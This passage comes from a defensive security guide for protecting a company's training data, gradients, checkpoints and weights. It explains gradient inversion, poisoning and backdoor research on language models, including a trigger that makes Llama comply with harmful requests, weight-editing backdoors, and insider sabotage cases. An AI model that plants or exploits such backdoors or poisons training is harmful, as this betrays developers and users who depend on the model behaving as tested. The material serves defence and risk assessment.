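The gradient of a batch of several records mixes their inputs. If a second record has the input (1, 3, 0) and a δ of 1.5 for the same output, the two records' contributions add up to (3, 4, 1) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1.5, 2, 0.5), a weighted average of the two inputs that matches neither.

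Another row mixes the same two inputs in different proportions and might come to (4, 2, 2). Every row therefore lies in the plane that contains both inputs, and an attacker can test a guess by checking whether it lies in that plane. The true input (3, −1, 2) passes because it equals 1.5 × (4, 2, 2) − (3, 4, 1), and (2, 2, 2) fails because it lies outside the plane. With a third, linearly independent input, the mixtures fill the whole three-dimensional space, so every guess passes.

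In a language model, each token passes through the layer as a separate input, so a 200-token email behaves like a batch of 200 records.

An ordinary training run discards each gradient after using it. Full gradients survive if an engineer saves them to investigate a crash, or in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together by exchanging gradients instead of data. Most research on gradient inversion, the recovery of data from gradients, concerns federated learning. Experiment trackers usually record only the gradient's overall size, a single number per step, which is too little information to contain an email.

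### Recovering text from batches

The older method is to guess a batch and improve the guess. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives its general form: the attacker starts with a random batch B and adjusts it to minimise

D( ∇L(B), ∇L(B*) ),

where B* is the private batch and D measures how far apart the two gradients are. *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which Zhu, Liu and Han published in 2019, introduced this approach. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), it was the first to show that an attack designed for image models could also recover part of the training data of BERT, a language model. Text is again harder than images, because the adjusted numbers must match real tokens.

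*DAGER* (2024) uses the plane test instead of guessing. The attack takes the gradient of the first attention layer, which is a linear layer followed by a step that lets tokens influence one another, and checks every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a batch of 32 sentences on GPT-2, this cut about 50,000 possible first tokens to fewer than 300. A second check, on the next attention layer, left only the 32 correct ones. The attack then extends each sentence one token at a time and keeps only the extensions that pass.

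The table gives results on short English sentences. ROUGE-1 scores the single-word overlap between the recovered and original text from 0 to 100. LAMP is a guess-and-improve attack that uses a second language model to favour plausible text.

| Attack | Model | Sentences in the batch | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | GPT-2 | 1 | 73.3 |
| LAMP | GPT-2 | 8 | 8.9 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | 64 | 100.0 |
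| DAGER | GPT-2 | 128 | 30.3 |
| DAGER | LLaMA-2 7B | 128 | 99.5 |

LLaMA-2 7B, the larger model, leaked more than GPT-2. Exact recovery requires the batch to have fewer tokens than the layer's width, which is 768 in this GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. On longer sentences from film reviews, DAGER's score on GPT-2 fell from 98.0 to 2.8 when the batch grew from 32 sentences to 64.

A defender can make the same comparison before running any attack. If the mail-order shop's model is 768 numbers wide, three 200-token emails stay under the limit and four exceed it. A batch of 64 has 12,800 tokens, nearly 17 times the limit.

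### How firm the limit is

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) calls this limit "the wall for text recovery" but describes a way to partly overcome it. An attacker who has recovered some sentences can compute their share of the gradient and subtract it. The remainder mixes fewer sentences, so the attacker can recover some that were hidden before.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) goes further by giving up exact recovery. Its program shortlists likely tokens and builds candidate sentences from them, preferring fluent ones. It then computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients best add up to the saved one. On the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, with 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens in a batch, it scored 76.4 against DAGER's 31.6 on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. It still recovered some text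 from batches of 128.

A score of 76 may overstate the harm, since a program that selects for fluent text can fill a gap with a plausible word. The sensitive part of a customer's email is often a name or a phone number, which fluency doesn't help to guess. A defender who tests such an attack on her own gradients should use invented emails, as in the audit of the weights, and count how many of the invented phone numbers the attack recovers.

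She should also try more than one attack. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the gradients of Gemma 3 4B. For batches of eight 16-token sequences, DAGER's score fell from 85.8 to zero. Their own attack still scored 83.9, because it gradually moves a guess towards the right space instead of applying a strict threshold. With a hundred times as much noise, it scored 19.4 on batches of eight and 71.1 on single sequences. The model's accuracy hardly changed until the noise's standard deviation passed 0.01, ten times the highest level they attacked. Stronger noise might therefore protect the text and leave the model useful, but their experiment doesn't show it.

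Fine-tuning with LoRA makes text recovery harder. LoRA freezes the model and trains only small added matrices, whose width is called the rank. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that DAGER then works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. Even 64 tokens is less than a third of one of the shop's emails. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 with LoRA, but at a rank of 256. The attack in *MineGrad* has no such limit, but the attacker must tamper with the model before training, which requires permission to change files.

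Results for images are similar. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked image models fine-tuned with LoRA. At a batch size of 4, it raised one reconstruction method's similarity score from 0.126 to 0.628, out of a maximum of 1. The improvement was smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks of this kind in *SoK* and concluded that they pose a limited threat to practical federated systems, because their successes depend on ideal settings. That conclusion is out of date for small batches of text, since DAGER appeared a month later and the other text attacks in 2026. It remains reasonable for batches far above the token limit.

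An insider may also have an advantage over the attackers in these experiments. If he has a list of emails that might be in the batch, he can skip the first two stages of Li and Li's method and check which gradients add up.

### Calculating a gradient from two checkpoints

Someone with the weights before and after one step of plain gradient descent can work backwards to the gradient:

g = (w_old − w_new) / η.

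If a weight falls from 0.800 to 0.785 between two checkpoints at a learning rate of 0.01, its gradient was 0.015 / 0.01 = 1.5. Repeating this for every weight gives the full gradient, which is as open to inversion attacks as a saved one. The calculation requires both checkpoints and the learning rate, which is a single number in a settings file that looks harmless.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. With a decay of 0.1 and an old weight of 0.800, the decay accounts for 0.1 × 0.800 = 0.08 of the 1.5, so the gradient of the loss was 1.42. Rounding also affects the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.8 are about 0.004 apart. If the developer saved the weights in this format, the example gives 1.56 instead of 1.5, and a change much smaller than 0.004 may not appear in the saved weights.

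Adam divides each step by a number that depends on earlier gradients, so two sets of weights and the learning rate no longer suffice. The optimizer state fills the gap. Its first running average, m, changes at each step by the rule

m_new = β·m_old + (1 − β)·g,

where β is another setting, often 0.9. If m goes from 0.20 to 0.33, then g = (0.33 − 0.9 × 0.20) / 0.1 = 1.5. With the optimizer state from two successive steps, the attacker doesn't need the weights for this calculation.

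A single optimizer state gives the attacker only a weighted average of past gradients. The latest gradient counts for 10 per cent, the one before it for 9 per cent, and the last ten together for about 65 per cent. At the shop, where each batch contains 64 emails, those ten gradients cover 640 emails.

### Why distance between checkpoints matters

Saved checkpoints are rarely one step apart. The difference between two of the shop's might cover 2,000 steps:

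w₀ − w₂₀₀₀ = η·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₂₀₀₀).

These steps processed 128,000 emails, or 25.6 million tokens, more than 33,000 times the limit for the plane test. A gradient of +1.5 at one step and one of −1.5 at another cancel in the total. The program also computed each gradient at slightly different weights, and nobody saved the intermediate weights, so the attacker can't check a guess by recomputing the steps.

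The number of different records may matter more than the number of training steps. *DAGER* tests an attacker who sees GPT-2 only before and after many steps on the same 16 sentences. The attack still scored 95.4 after 40 steps and 96.0 after 80. With a learning rate five times as high, the weights moved further and the score dropped to 84.2. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a handful of complaints therefore can't rely on the number of steps to hide them.

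The starting weights can also leak, since anyone with the code may be able to regenerate them if the settings file records the random seed. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) mentions an attack that recovers a whole training set from the starting and final weights, though only for an idealised network of infinite width. For ordinary networks, the reconstruction may not be unique. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studied an attack that reconstructs data from the final weights and proved that many different training sets can fit equally well, some of them far from the real one. Under certain assumptions about the data, this holds even if the attacker knows more about the training procedure. The attacker does better if he knows what the records should look like, and someone trying to recover customers' emails already has a good idea of that.

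None of this proves that widely spaced checkpoints are safe. The shop's checkpoint has 100 million numbers, more than the tokens processed between two saves, so the counts alone don't rule out recovering those tokens. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so an attacker can run all the tests for memorised text on it.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

Model registries often keep the versions from before and after an update. Suppose the shop updates its model with 500 new emails. The old model gives a sentence about a customer's hospital stay a probability of one in ten billion, and the new model gives it one in ten thousand. The probability of "Thank you for your email" rises only from one in 50 to one in 45. The millionfold rise suggests that the new emails contained the hospital sentence or something very similar.

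A thief who copies the registry also gets the older version of the model, which he can use as a reference model like the one the defender trained for her audit. He can search for unknown text by following the tokens whose probability rose most from the older version to the newer one. The fewer records an update contains, the more of the change each record accounts for.

A later survey of reconstruction attacks, also titled *SoK* (2025), describes Updates-Leak, an attack based on such a comparison. The attacker trains many shadow models to imitate the updating procedure and learns from them how changes in the model's output probabilities correspond to the records that caused them. Because the attack works from outputs, an outsider could try it, but only if they had queried the old version with the same inputs while it was still running. A thief with both model files can compare the two versions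 on any input at any time.

Deletion can expose a record in the same way. For example, a very simple model might store only the average value of four orders, $30. If one customer has her order removed and the average becomes $25, the total has fallen from $120 to $75, so her order was $45. Anyone with both versions of the model can work this out, although neither version reveals the amount by itself.

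For neural networks, the result depends on how the developer removes the record. Retraining from scratch in a new random order changes all the weights for reasons unrelated to the customer, which makes the comparison noisier. A method that needs less compute is to adjust the existing weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on her record. If the developer takes one such step for one record, the difference between the two versions is that record's gradient multiplied by the step size. Inversion attacks work best on gradients from small batches, and this batch contains only her email.

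Even without a newer version to compare it with, an old checkpoint is a problem because it still contains whatever it memorised about a person whose record was later deleted. A defender who promises deletion therefore has to find the earlier checkpoints as well as the record. The defender can measure the exposure by adding some planted emails in an update and removing others, then scoring them all with one version first and then with both.

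### Settings and methods as secrets

Hyperparameters can be valuable because finding good ones costs money. If the shop's engineers try 60 combinations at $100 per run, they spend $6,000 to find a setting that a competitor can copy and use in a single run. The experiment tracker also shows which 59 combinations were worse, so a competitor can avoid trying them.

An outsider can sometimes calculate a setting. Consider a model that predicts y as w·x and chooses w to minimise

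Σ (y − w·x)² + λw²,

where λ is a hyperparameter that discourages large weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

λ = Σxy / w − Σx².

For two records, with x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, the sums of xy and x² are 10 and 5. If the trained weight is 1.6, then λ = 10 / 1.6 − 5 = 1.25. The attacker needs the weights, the training data and the formula that the developer minimised, and training must have reached the minimum. Developers of large language models generally stop training well before that, so the equation doesn't hold.

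An insider can read the hyperparameter's value, 1.25, directly from the settings file, along with the learning-rate schedule, batch size and dataset mixture. There may be no equation for recovering these other settings. The checkpoint calculation also works in reverse, so someone with two successive checkpoints and the batch can compute the gradient and divide the change in weights by it to find the learning rate.

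A training method includes more than its settings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the theft of methods with the theft of weights. A thief who takes weights can immediately run or fine-tune the model without doing any research. A stolen method gives him no model, but he can apply it to every model he builds afterwards and adapt it to his own machines. Some of the most important methods are also short enough for one person to remember. The researchers cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

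A stolen recipe for training a large model is worth little to a thief without computing power, data and skilled engineers, though he could sell it to someone who has them. The report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of good methods making up for a lack of hardware, because its models reportedly competed with leading American ones using far less computing power. But DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. According to a footnote in the report, the company's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

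The condition is weaker for methods that developers apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning and prompting techniques. These methods are cheap, and a small team could use them on a model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reason from general properties and do not try to measure how much damage the theft of any particular method would do. Their comparison helps a large developer decide what to protect, but the shop's batch size is probably worth nothing to anyone else.

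### Prompt logs and DeepSeek's open database

An attacker can read logs of users' prompts directly, without inversion. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz searched the public internet for DeepSeek's systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services (Fortune, 2025).

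The database gave visitors full control, so an intruder could have done more than read the logs. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on the configuration, but its researchers stopped after listing what was there and did not test this. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz does not say whether anyone else had found it first.

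Attempts to extract a passage from a model's weights usually fail, but someone who opened this database could read every chat in it on the first attempt. Many of the million log entries record the operation of the service rather than conversations. No property of the model, such as its size or how little it had memorised, would have protected the users whose chats were in the database. The tracing of permissions should also include the keys.

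Experiment trackers can hold similar text in smaller amounts. If the shop's engineers log sample replies beside the emails that prompted them, the four product managers who use the tracker to view loss curves can also read real customers' emails. If the tracker saves the loss for each record, an attacker with access to it also has the values he needs for membership inference.

### Ranking the artifacts

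The ranking below is for the shop, and it starts with the files that would let a thief read customers' data most directly. A laboratory with an unpublished training method would rank code and settings near the top.

| Rank | Artifact | What it reveals alone | What it reveals in combination | Need the shop keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt logs | Customers' words, and any keys that someone logged | With account records, who wrote each message | Only until staff have dealt with failures |
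| 2 | Datasets | Every email in them | With the model, which emails it has memorised | The cleaned copy, while retraining is likely; the original export only for a stated reason |
| 3 | Full gradients from small batches | Sometimes the exact input | With the weights, whole sentences | No, once the engineer has found the fault |
| 4 | Successive checkpoints with optimizer state | Memorised text | With the settings, the gradient of one step | No, one recent checkpoint is enough to resume |
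| 5 | Versions before and after an update or deletion | Memorised text | Together, what the shop added or removed | The current version, and an older one only while the shop might return to it |
| 6 | Released weights | Memorised text | With a reference model, better evidence of membership | Yes, while the product runs |
| 7 | Checkpoints thousands of steps apart | Memorised text | Together, a blurred total of many gradients | A few at most, since some privacy guarantees cover only the final weights |
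| 8 | Code and settings | The training method | With checkpoints, the numbers that turn differences into gradients | Yes, to repeat or explain a run |
| 9 | Loss curves and gradient sizes | How training went | With the settings, which choices worked | Yes, if they contain no text, keys or losses for single records |

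## Checking what an attacker with write access could change

Permission to manage a storage area normally includes reading, replacing and deleting files. An administrator needs all three to publish releases, restore damaged checkpoints and clear out old runs. Anyone who steals her credential can do the same. At the mail-order shop, the key left in the tracker would let even a product manager change the checkpoints.

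In a criminal case in Beijing, an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of company data, including another department's training material and models, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). In the summer of 2024 the company had told its staff to move their files to new servers and said they would lose access to the old ones. Wang's old password still worked on 3 September, and he used it to log in to the old servers and order a forced deletion with full administrator rights. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after the data was lost. Wang said he had thought the files were useless, but the authorities concluded that he wanted to free space for an acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

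Deletion is hard to miss for long, so an attacker who wants his change to last can instead alter the data, the weights or the training process (the code, settings and random numbers used to turn data into weights).

### Choosing poisoned records with gradients

An attacker poisons a dataset by adding or altering records so that the model later misbehaves. The goal is often a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a certain trigger. An accuracy test on ordinary inputs won't reveal the backdoor, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

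An attacker who wants a classifier to get one particular picture wrong can add that picture to the training data with the wrong label, but someone checking the dataset might notice. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who leaves every label correct and changes some pictures only slightly. In one example, the attacker wants the classifier to mistake a photograph of an otter for a Labrador.

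He starts with a trained model and computes g_target, the gradient that the otter would produce in training if it had the label "Labrador". He then adjusts some real Labrador pictures until their combined gradient, g_poison, points the same way, by minimising

B = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖).

The fraction is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a model with two weights, the gradients might be (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so B = 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04. When the victim's program takes a step of −η·(4, 3) to fit the Labradors, the loss on the mislabelled otter also falls by about 24η.

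The attack worked 80 per cent of the time on newly trained ResNet-18 networks when the attacker altered 0.05 per cent of ImageNet's images by up to 8 brightness steps. The attacker knew the architecture but not the starting weights, and needed only a public model to prepare the images. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, images prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 per cent of trials against that architecture and 8 per cent against VGG11. Preparing them on a mixture of architectures that included VGG11 raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35 per cent. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) likewise reports that attacks prepared on substitute models do much worse than attacks by someone who knows the data, architecture and training scheme. For this kind of poisoning, stolen code and settings may therefore help more than the final weights.

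### A backdoor from 250 documents

Cruder poisoning can also work. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

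A backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. An attacker therefore needed about the same number of documents for each model, rather than a fixed share of its training data.

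The researchers chose gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, because they could measure it without further training. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more to the attack's success than the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

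Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They also did not test complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain circumstances. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they were as long as 2,100 of the shop's emails. The shop therefore can't assume that 250 emails would be enough, and the experiments don't show whether short messages would work as well.

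### What knowledge of the model adds

The success of a poisoning attack depends heavily on which examples the attacker picks. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples in three fine-tuning set-ups. The attack success rate still ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. A defender who tests only random selections can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

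Their best selection method works without the victim's weights. It fine-tunes and tests a model a few hundred times, trains a small language model to predict how well a set of examples will work from its text, and then tries the most promising sets. It beat the strongest methods that score examples one at a time by an average of 30 percentage points. Most of those methods need gradients or activations. A thief with the shop's code, settings and clean emails could rehearse this way on his own machines.

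An attacker can use gradients to hide poisoned training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models of up to 1.4 billion weights learn secret responses to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the training data. They did this by adding texts whose gradients were similar to those the secret would have produced. These texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, but the same method would defeat a defender who searches the data for the unwanted output. Inserting the secret directly worked better, so hiding it weakens the attack. The method also does not make the poisoned texts readable, so a person or a filter might still notice them.

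An insider who can already change labels and add records gains less from white-box knowledge than an outsider whose poisoned data must get past a reviewer.

### Editing the weights

With write access to the weights, an attacker can skip the data. He can fine-tune a stolen copy on poisoned examples and put it back under the old name, or he can calculate a small edit. Suppose one row of a layer is w = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and a phrase about refunds reaches the layer as k = (0, 2, 0). The row's output is w·k = 1, and the attacker wants 3. He adds

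(3 − 1) · k / (k·k) = (0, 1, 0),

which makes the row (0.2, 1.5, 0.1). Its output for k is now 3, while its output for an input perpendicular to k, such as (1, 0, 1), is still 0.3. In a real model most inputs overlap a little with k, so the edit has side effects, and the attacker must first use the model's activations to find a suitable layer. The edited file has the same size as before, and a test on ordinary emails may show nothing unusual.

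### When no test can find the backdoor

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors of this kind. Their two main constructions differ in what the test may examine.

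The first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Someone who can only send queries can't tell it from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

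A defender with the weights might recognise the added signature check, since this construction does not hide it. Even then, without the private key, she could not find an input that triggers it.

The second construction withstands a defender who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The program draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding his key to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. Telling his numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. This backdoor is easy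 to copy, though, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

The second proof requires the hidden layer to keep its initial random weights. Engineers usually train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would remain after such training. They prove a similar result for one other simple network under a different assumption. Their theorems concern classifiers, so they do not show that a language model such as the shop's can contain a backdoor that nobody with the weights could find.

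Further training may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to rebuild any network so that its gradient is exactly zero, so more gradient descent changes nothing. A defender who fine-tunes such a model and sees that no weight changes would at least have reason to be suspicious.

Write access to the weights or the random numbers can allow a better-hidden backdoor than write access to the data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if training can learn the trigger rule from n labelled examples of poisoned data, a defender with n such examples can learn the rule by running the same training. His experiments on four language models supported this. The defender still has to find examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part, and the argument doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights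 or the random numbers.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu. In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode (2024) reported that the company said his actions had not affected its official projects or other business.

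A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to Yang's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Much larger figures circulated when the story broke. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024) put the damage at $10 million, and rumours mentioned 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated.

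Accounts of what happened still differ. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or stalled another intern's jobs, about five times over about ten days. He admits misconduct but denies poisoning anything. Former colleagues then published an account alleging that he had begun in March and interfered with two projects. They say he added noise to a text encoder's weights and changed an optimizer so that training increased the loss. They also say he doubled the size of training steps while the logs showed normal values, and tied data shuffling to the clock so that nobody could reproduce a fault. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes this account as one side's statement and says Tian had not publicly replied to it.

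The colleagues' allegations remain unproven, but a defender can use them as test cases, because even in Tian's account, an intern interfered with someone else's training.

### Four checks, in order

The checks that take the least effort come first. Two of the checks use a hash, a short string computed from a file. The hash will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

1. Sign each artifact when it is finished. A signing service computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The product then checks the signature whenever it loads the weights, so the check also covers a swap made after the file left the registry. A signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file was clean at the time.
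2. Keep a list of hashes under separate credentials, with version numbers and dates. This catches someone who puts back an old release with a valid signature. The list should cover the software installed on the training machines as well as the code repository, because an attacker could alter an optimizer in either place.
3. Record where the data came from. The shop can match every cleaned email to one in its mail system. If the dataset holds 200,250 emails and only 200,000 match, somebody has to explain the other 250. To find altered wording, the defender reruns the cleaning program on the original emails and compares the results.
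4. Retrain from a trusted point, meaning a checkpoint that matches the separate list and predates any suspected change, with checked code and data. The shop's run has 20 checkpoints, so repeating one interval between them costs about a twentieth of the run. If an attacker interfered in one interval, five replays chosen at random have about a 25 per cent chance of including it. Rounding differs between machines, so a very small edit could pass as a rounding difference.

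The table shows which changes each check would catch.

| Change | Signature | Separate hash list | Data origin | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights in the registry | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the edit is larger than rounding differences |
| An old signed release in place of the new one | No | Yes | No | No |
| Invented emails added before anyone hashed the dataset | No | No | Yes | No, if they are still in the data |
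| Poisoned emails that a real customer sent | No | No | No | No |
| Altered training code | Yes, if the trainer runs only signed code | Yes, if the list covers it | No | Yes, with clean code |
| Random numbers with a hidden pattern | No | No | No | Only from the start, with the defender's own random numbers |

The last row follows a suggestion by Goldwasser and colleagues that whoever checks the training should also supply its randomness. Retraining this way replaces the suspect model but does not show whether that model had a backdoor.

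Comparing hashes won't reveal a change to the weights if one administrator can edit both the weights file and the list of hashes. A thief with that administrator's credential can replace the weights and put the new file's hash in the list. Anyone who then compares the file with the list will see that the hashes match and conclude that nothing has changed. Signatures fail in the same way if the administrator's account can use the signing key, because the thief can sign the replacement file.

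Storing the hash list on another server doesn't help if the attacker's account can reach that server through a second account. The defender should therefore trace who can access the hash list and the signing key, as she does for the other artifacts, and make sure that no chain of permissions leads from the repository's administrators to either. Requiring a second person to approve every new entry would also stop a thief with only one credential from adding entries. The reliability of Hugging Face's report that it found no tampering with public models after the July 2026 intrusion likewise depends on comparison records that the intruders could not change.

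## Restricting access to the artifacts

Tracing showed that 12 people could read the mail-order shop's checkpoints, although only two had direct permission. A team can use seven controls to reduce the number of people with access or limit what a thief can take. It should start with the copies, because a strict rule on the registry does not protect a forgotten backup.

### Remove spare copies

Deleting a copy prevents anyone from stealing it, however they got in. RAND divides security into five levels. At level 2, weights are kept on servers, never on laptops, and the organisation regularly searches its network for stray copies. At level 3, weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make further copies themselves. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, said in the talk *Security* that staff at some developers still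 had weights on their own laptops in May 2025.

Deleting checkpoints makes the training harder to check. An engineer who suspects tampering has to repeat a twentieth of the run if the shop keeps all 20 checkpoints, but a quarter of it if the shop keeps only four, evenly spaced. Researchers also can no longer load any old version they are curious about.

Copies of an artifact can easily reappear after they have been deleted. Someone may make one while fixing a fault and forget it, or the backup system may keep deleted files for another year. If all copies are encrypted and depend on one key in a key management system, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once, including those nobody can find. This protection fails if someone has exported the key or saved a decrypted file.

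### Replace lasting keys with short-lived ones tied to a device

The trainer's storage key was in the shop's experiment tracker for months and worked the whole time. If it had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to almost anyone who found it later. Short-lived keys stop thefts that begin with old logs, old code or a former employee's notes, but they do little against a thief who acts at once, because the shop's files take only minutes to copy.

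Tying the access key to a device partly protects against stolen credentials. A chip in the laptop or server creates a private key and never releases it. With each request, the storage service sends a new random number, the chip signs it, and the service checks the signature. A thief who has copied a token to his own machine can't produce the signature. RAND's level 2 requires people to use a hardware security key, either for every sensitive action or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. At level 3, nobody has permanent access, and staff must renew their permissions periodically.

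A thief who controls a device can still use a token bound to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their own code on one of its workers. A device-bound token would have stopped them from using that worker's identity on an outside machine, but not on the worker itself.

A long training run has to renew its tokens automatically, and it may stop if the renewal service fails overnight. After a few such failures, an engineer is tempted to create a permanent key for one service account. A team can also undo the protection of one-hour tokens without noticing, by issuing them with a renewal token that lasts a year. Anyone who steals the renewal token can use it to get new access tokens for up to a year.

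### Separate reading from administration

A storage administrator can create folders, set permissions and restore damaged files without reading a customer's email. The team can therefore encrypt the files and give control of the decryption keys to a different administrator. A thief who steals only one administrator's credential then gets either the encrypted files or the keys, but not both, so he can't read the data.

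Encryption doesn't protect files from deletion. In the Beijing case, the engineer Wang's old password was enough to destroy 89 terabytes. If the storage system keeps deleted files for a set period that no single administrator can shorten, staff have time to notice the deletion. This also delays the removal of spare copies, so the team has to choose a period long enough to notice a deletion but short enough to remove spare copies promptly.

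Restoring a checkpoint now takes two people, which is hard for a small company with only two administrators. When one goes on holiday, the other will probably be given both roles and keep them afterwards because nobody remembers to remove the second.

The most common weakness is the power to grant permissions. An administrator who can't read the emails but can change the list of readers can add himself. Cloud accounts usually also have an owner or recovery identity whose access the roles don't limit. The defender should count both as readers when tracing access, and alert somebody outside the administrators' group to every new grant.

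### Let staff use the model without holding its weights

RAND describes three ways to let staff work with a model without handing them the file.

One way to restrict access is to expose only a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. The public service accepts text and returns tokens or logits. Trusted researchers get two more functions for fine-tuning. The first takes token embeddings and returns the final layer's output. The second takes the gradient with respect to that output and returns the gradient with respect to the input embeddings.

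The review has to consider what someone could learn by calling a function repeatedly. If a function computes w·x for any x the caller chooses, it returns the first weight for the input (1, 0, 0) and the second for (0, 1, 0). RAND warns about functions that return one weight by its position and functions that let the caller choose any loss. Even logits can reveal weights, and Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the last layer of commercial models. Developers therefore have to test any claim that an interface cannot return weights.

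RAND's other two arrangements allow more freedom. Researchers can run any code they like alongside the weights on a server that releases very little output, or they can work in a room where the computer has no outside connection and no storage device is allowed in or out. RAND would give at most 100 people access to the server and 50 access to the room, and would let at most 20 copy the weights. Some of the experts it interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

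All three arrangements make it harder for an insider to leave with the model, but he can still run computations on it while he works there. The fine-tuning functions return the input gradients needed to attack an image model, and a function that reports the loss gives him exact values for membership inference. The developer gains a record of his use, because each call passes through a system that can log and count it. It would have no such record if he ran a stolen copy.

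This control burdens researchers more than the ones above. RAND notes that many existing workflows don't fit any of the three arrangements, because popular software for debugging, or for studying how a model reaches its answers, needs the full weights. Exceptions therefore tend to start with these workflows. A team with a deadline gets a mode that skips the interface, or an older service without the restrictions keeps running because someone's program depends on it.

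### Require two people for exceptions

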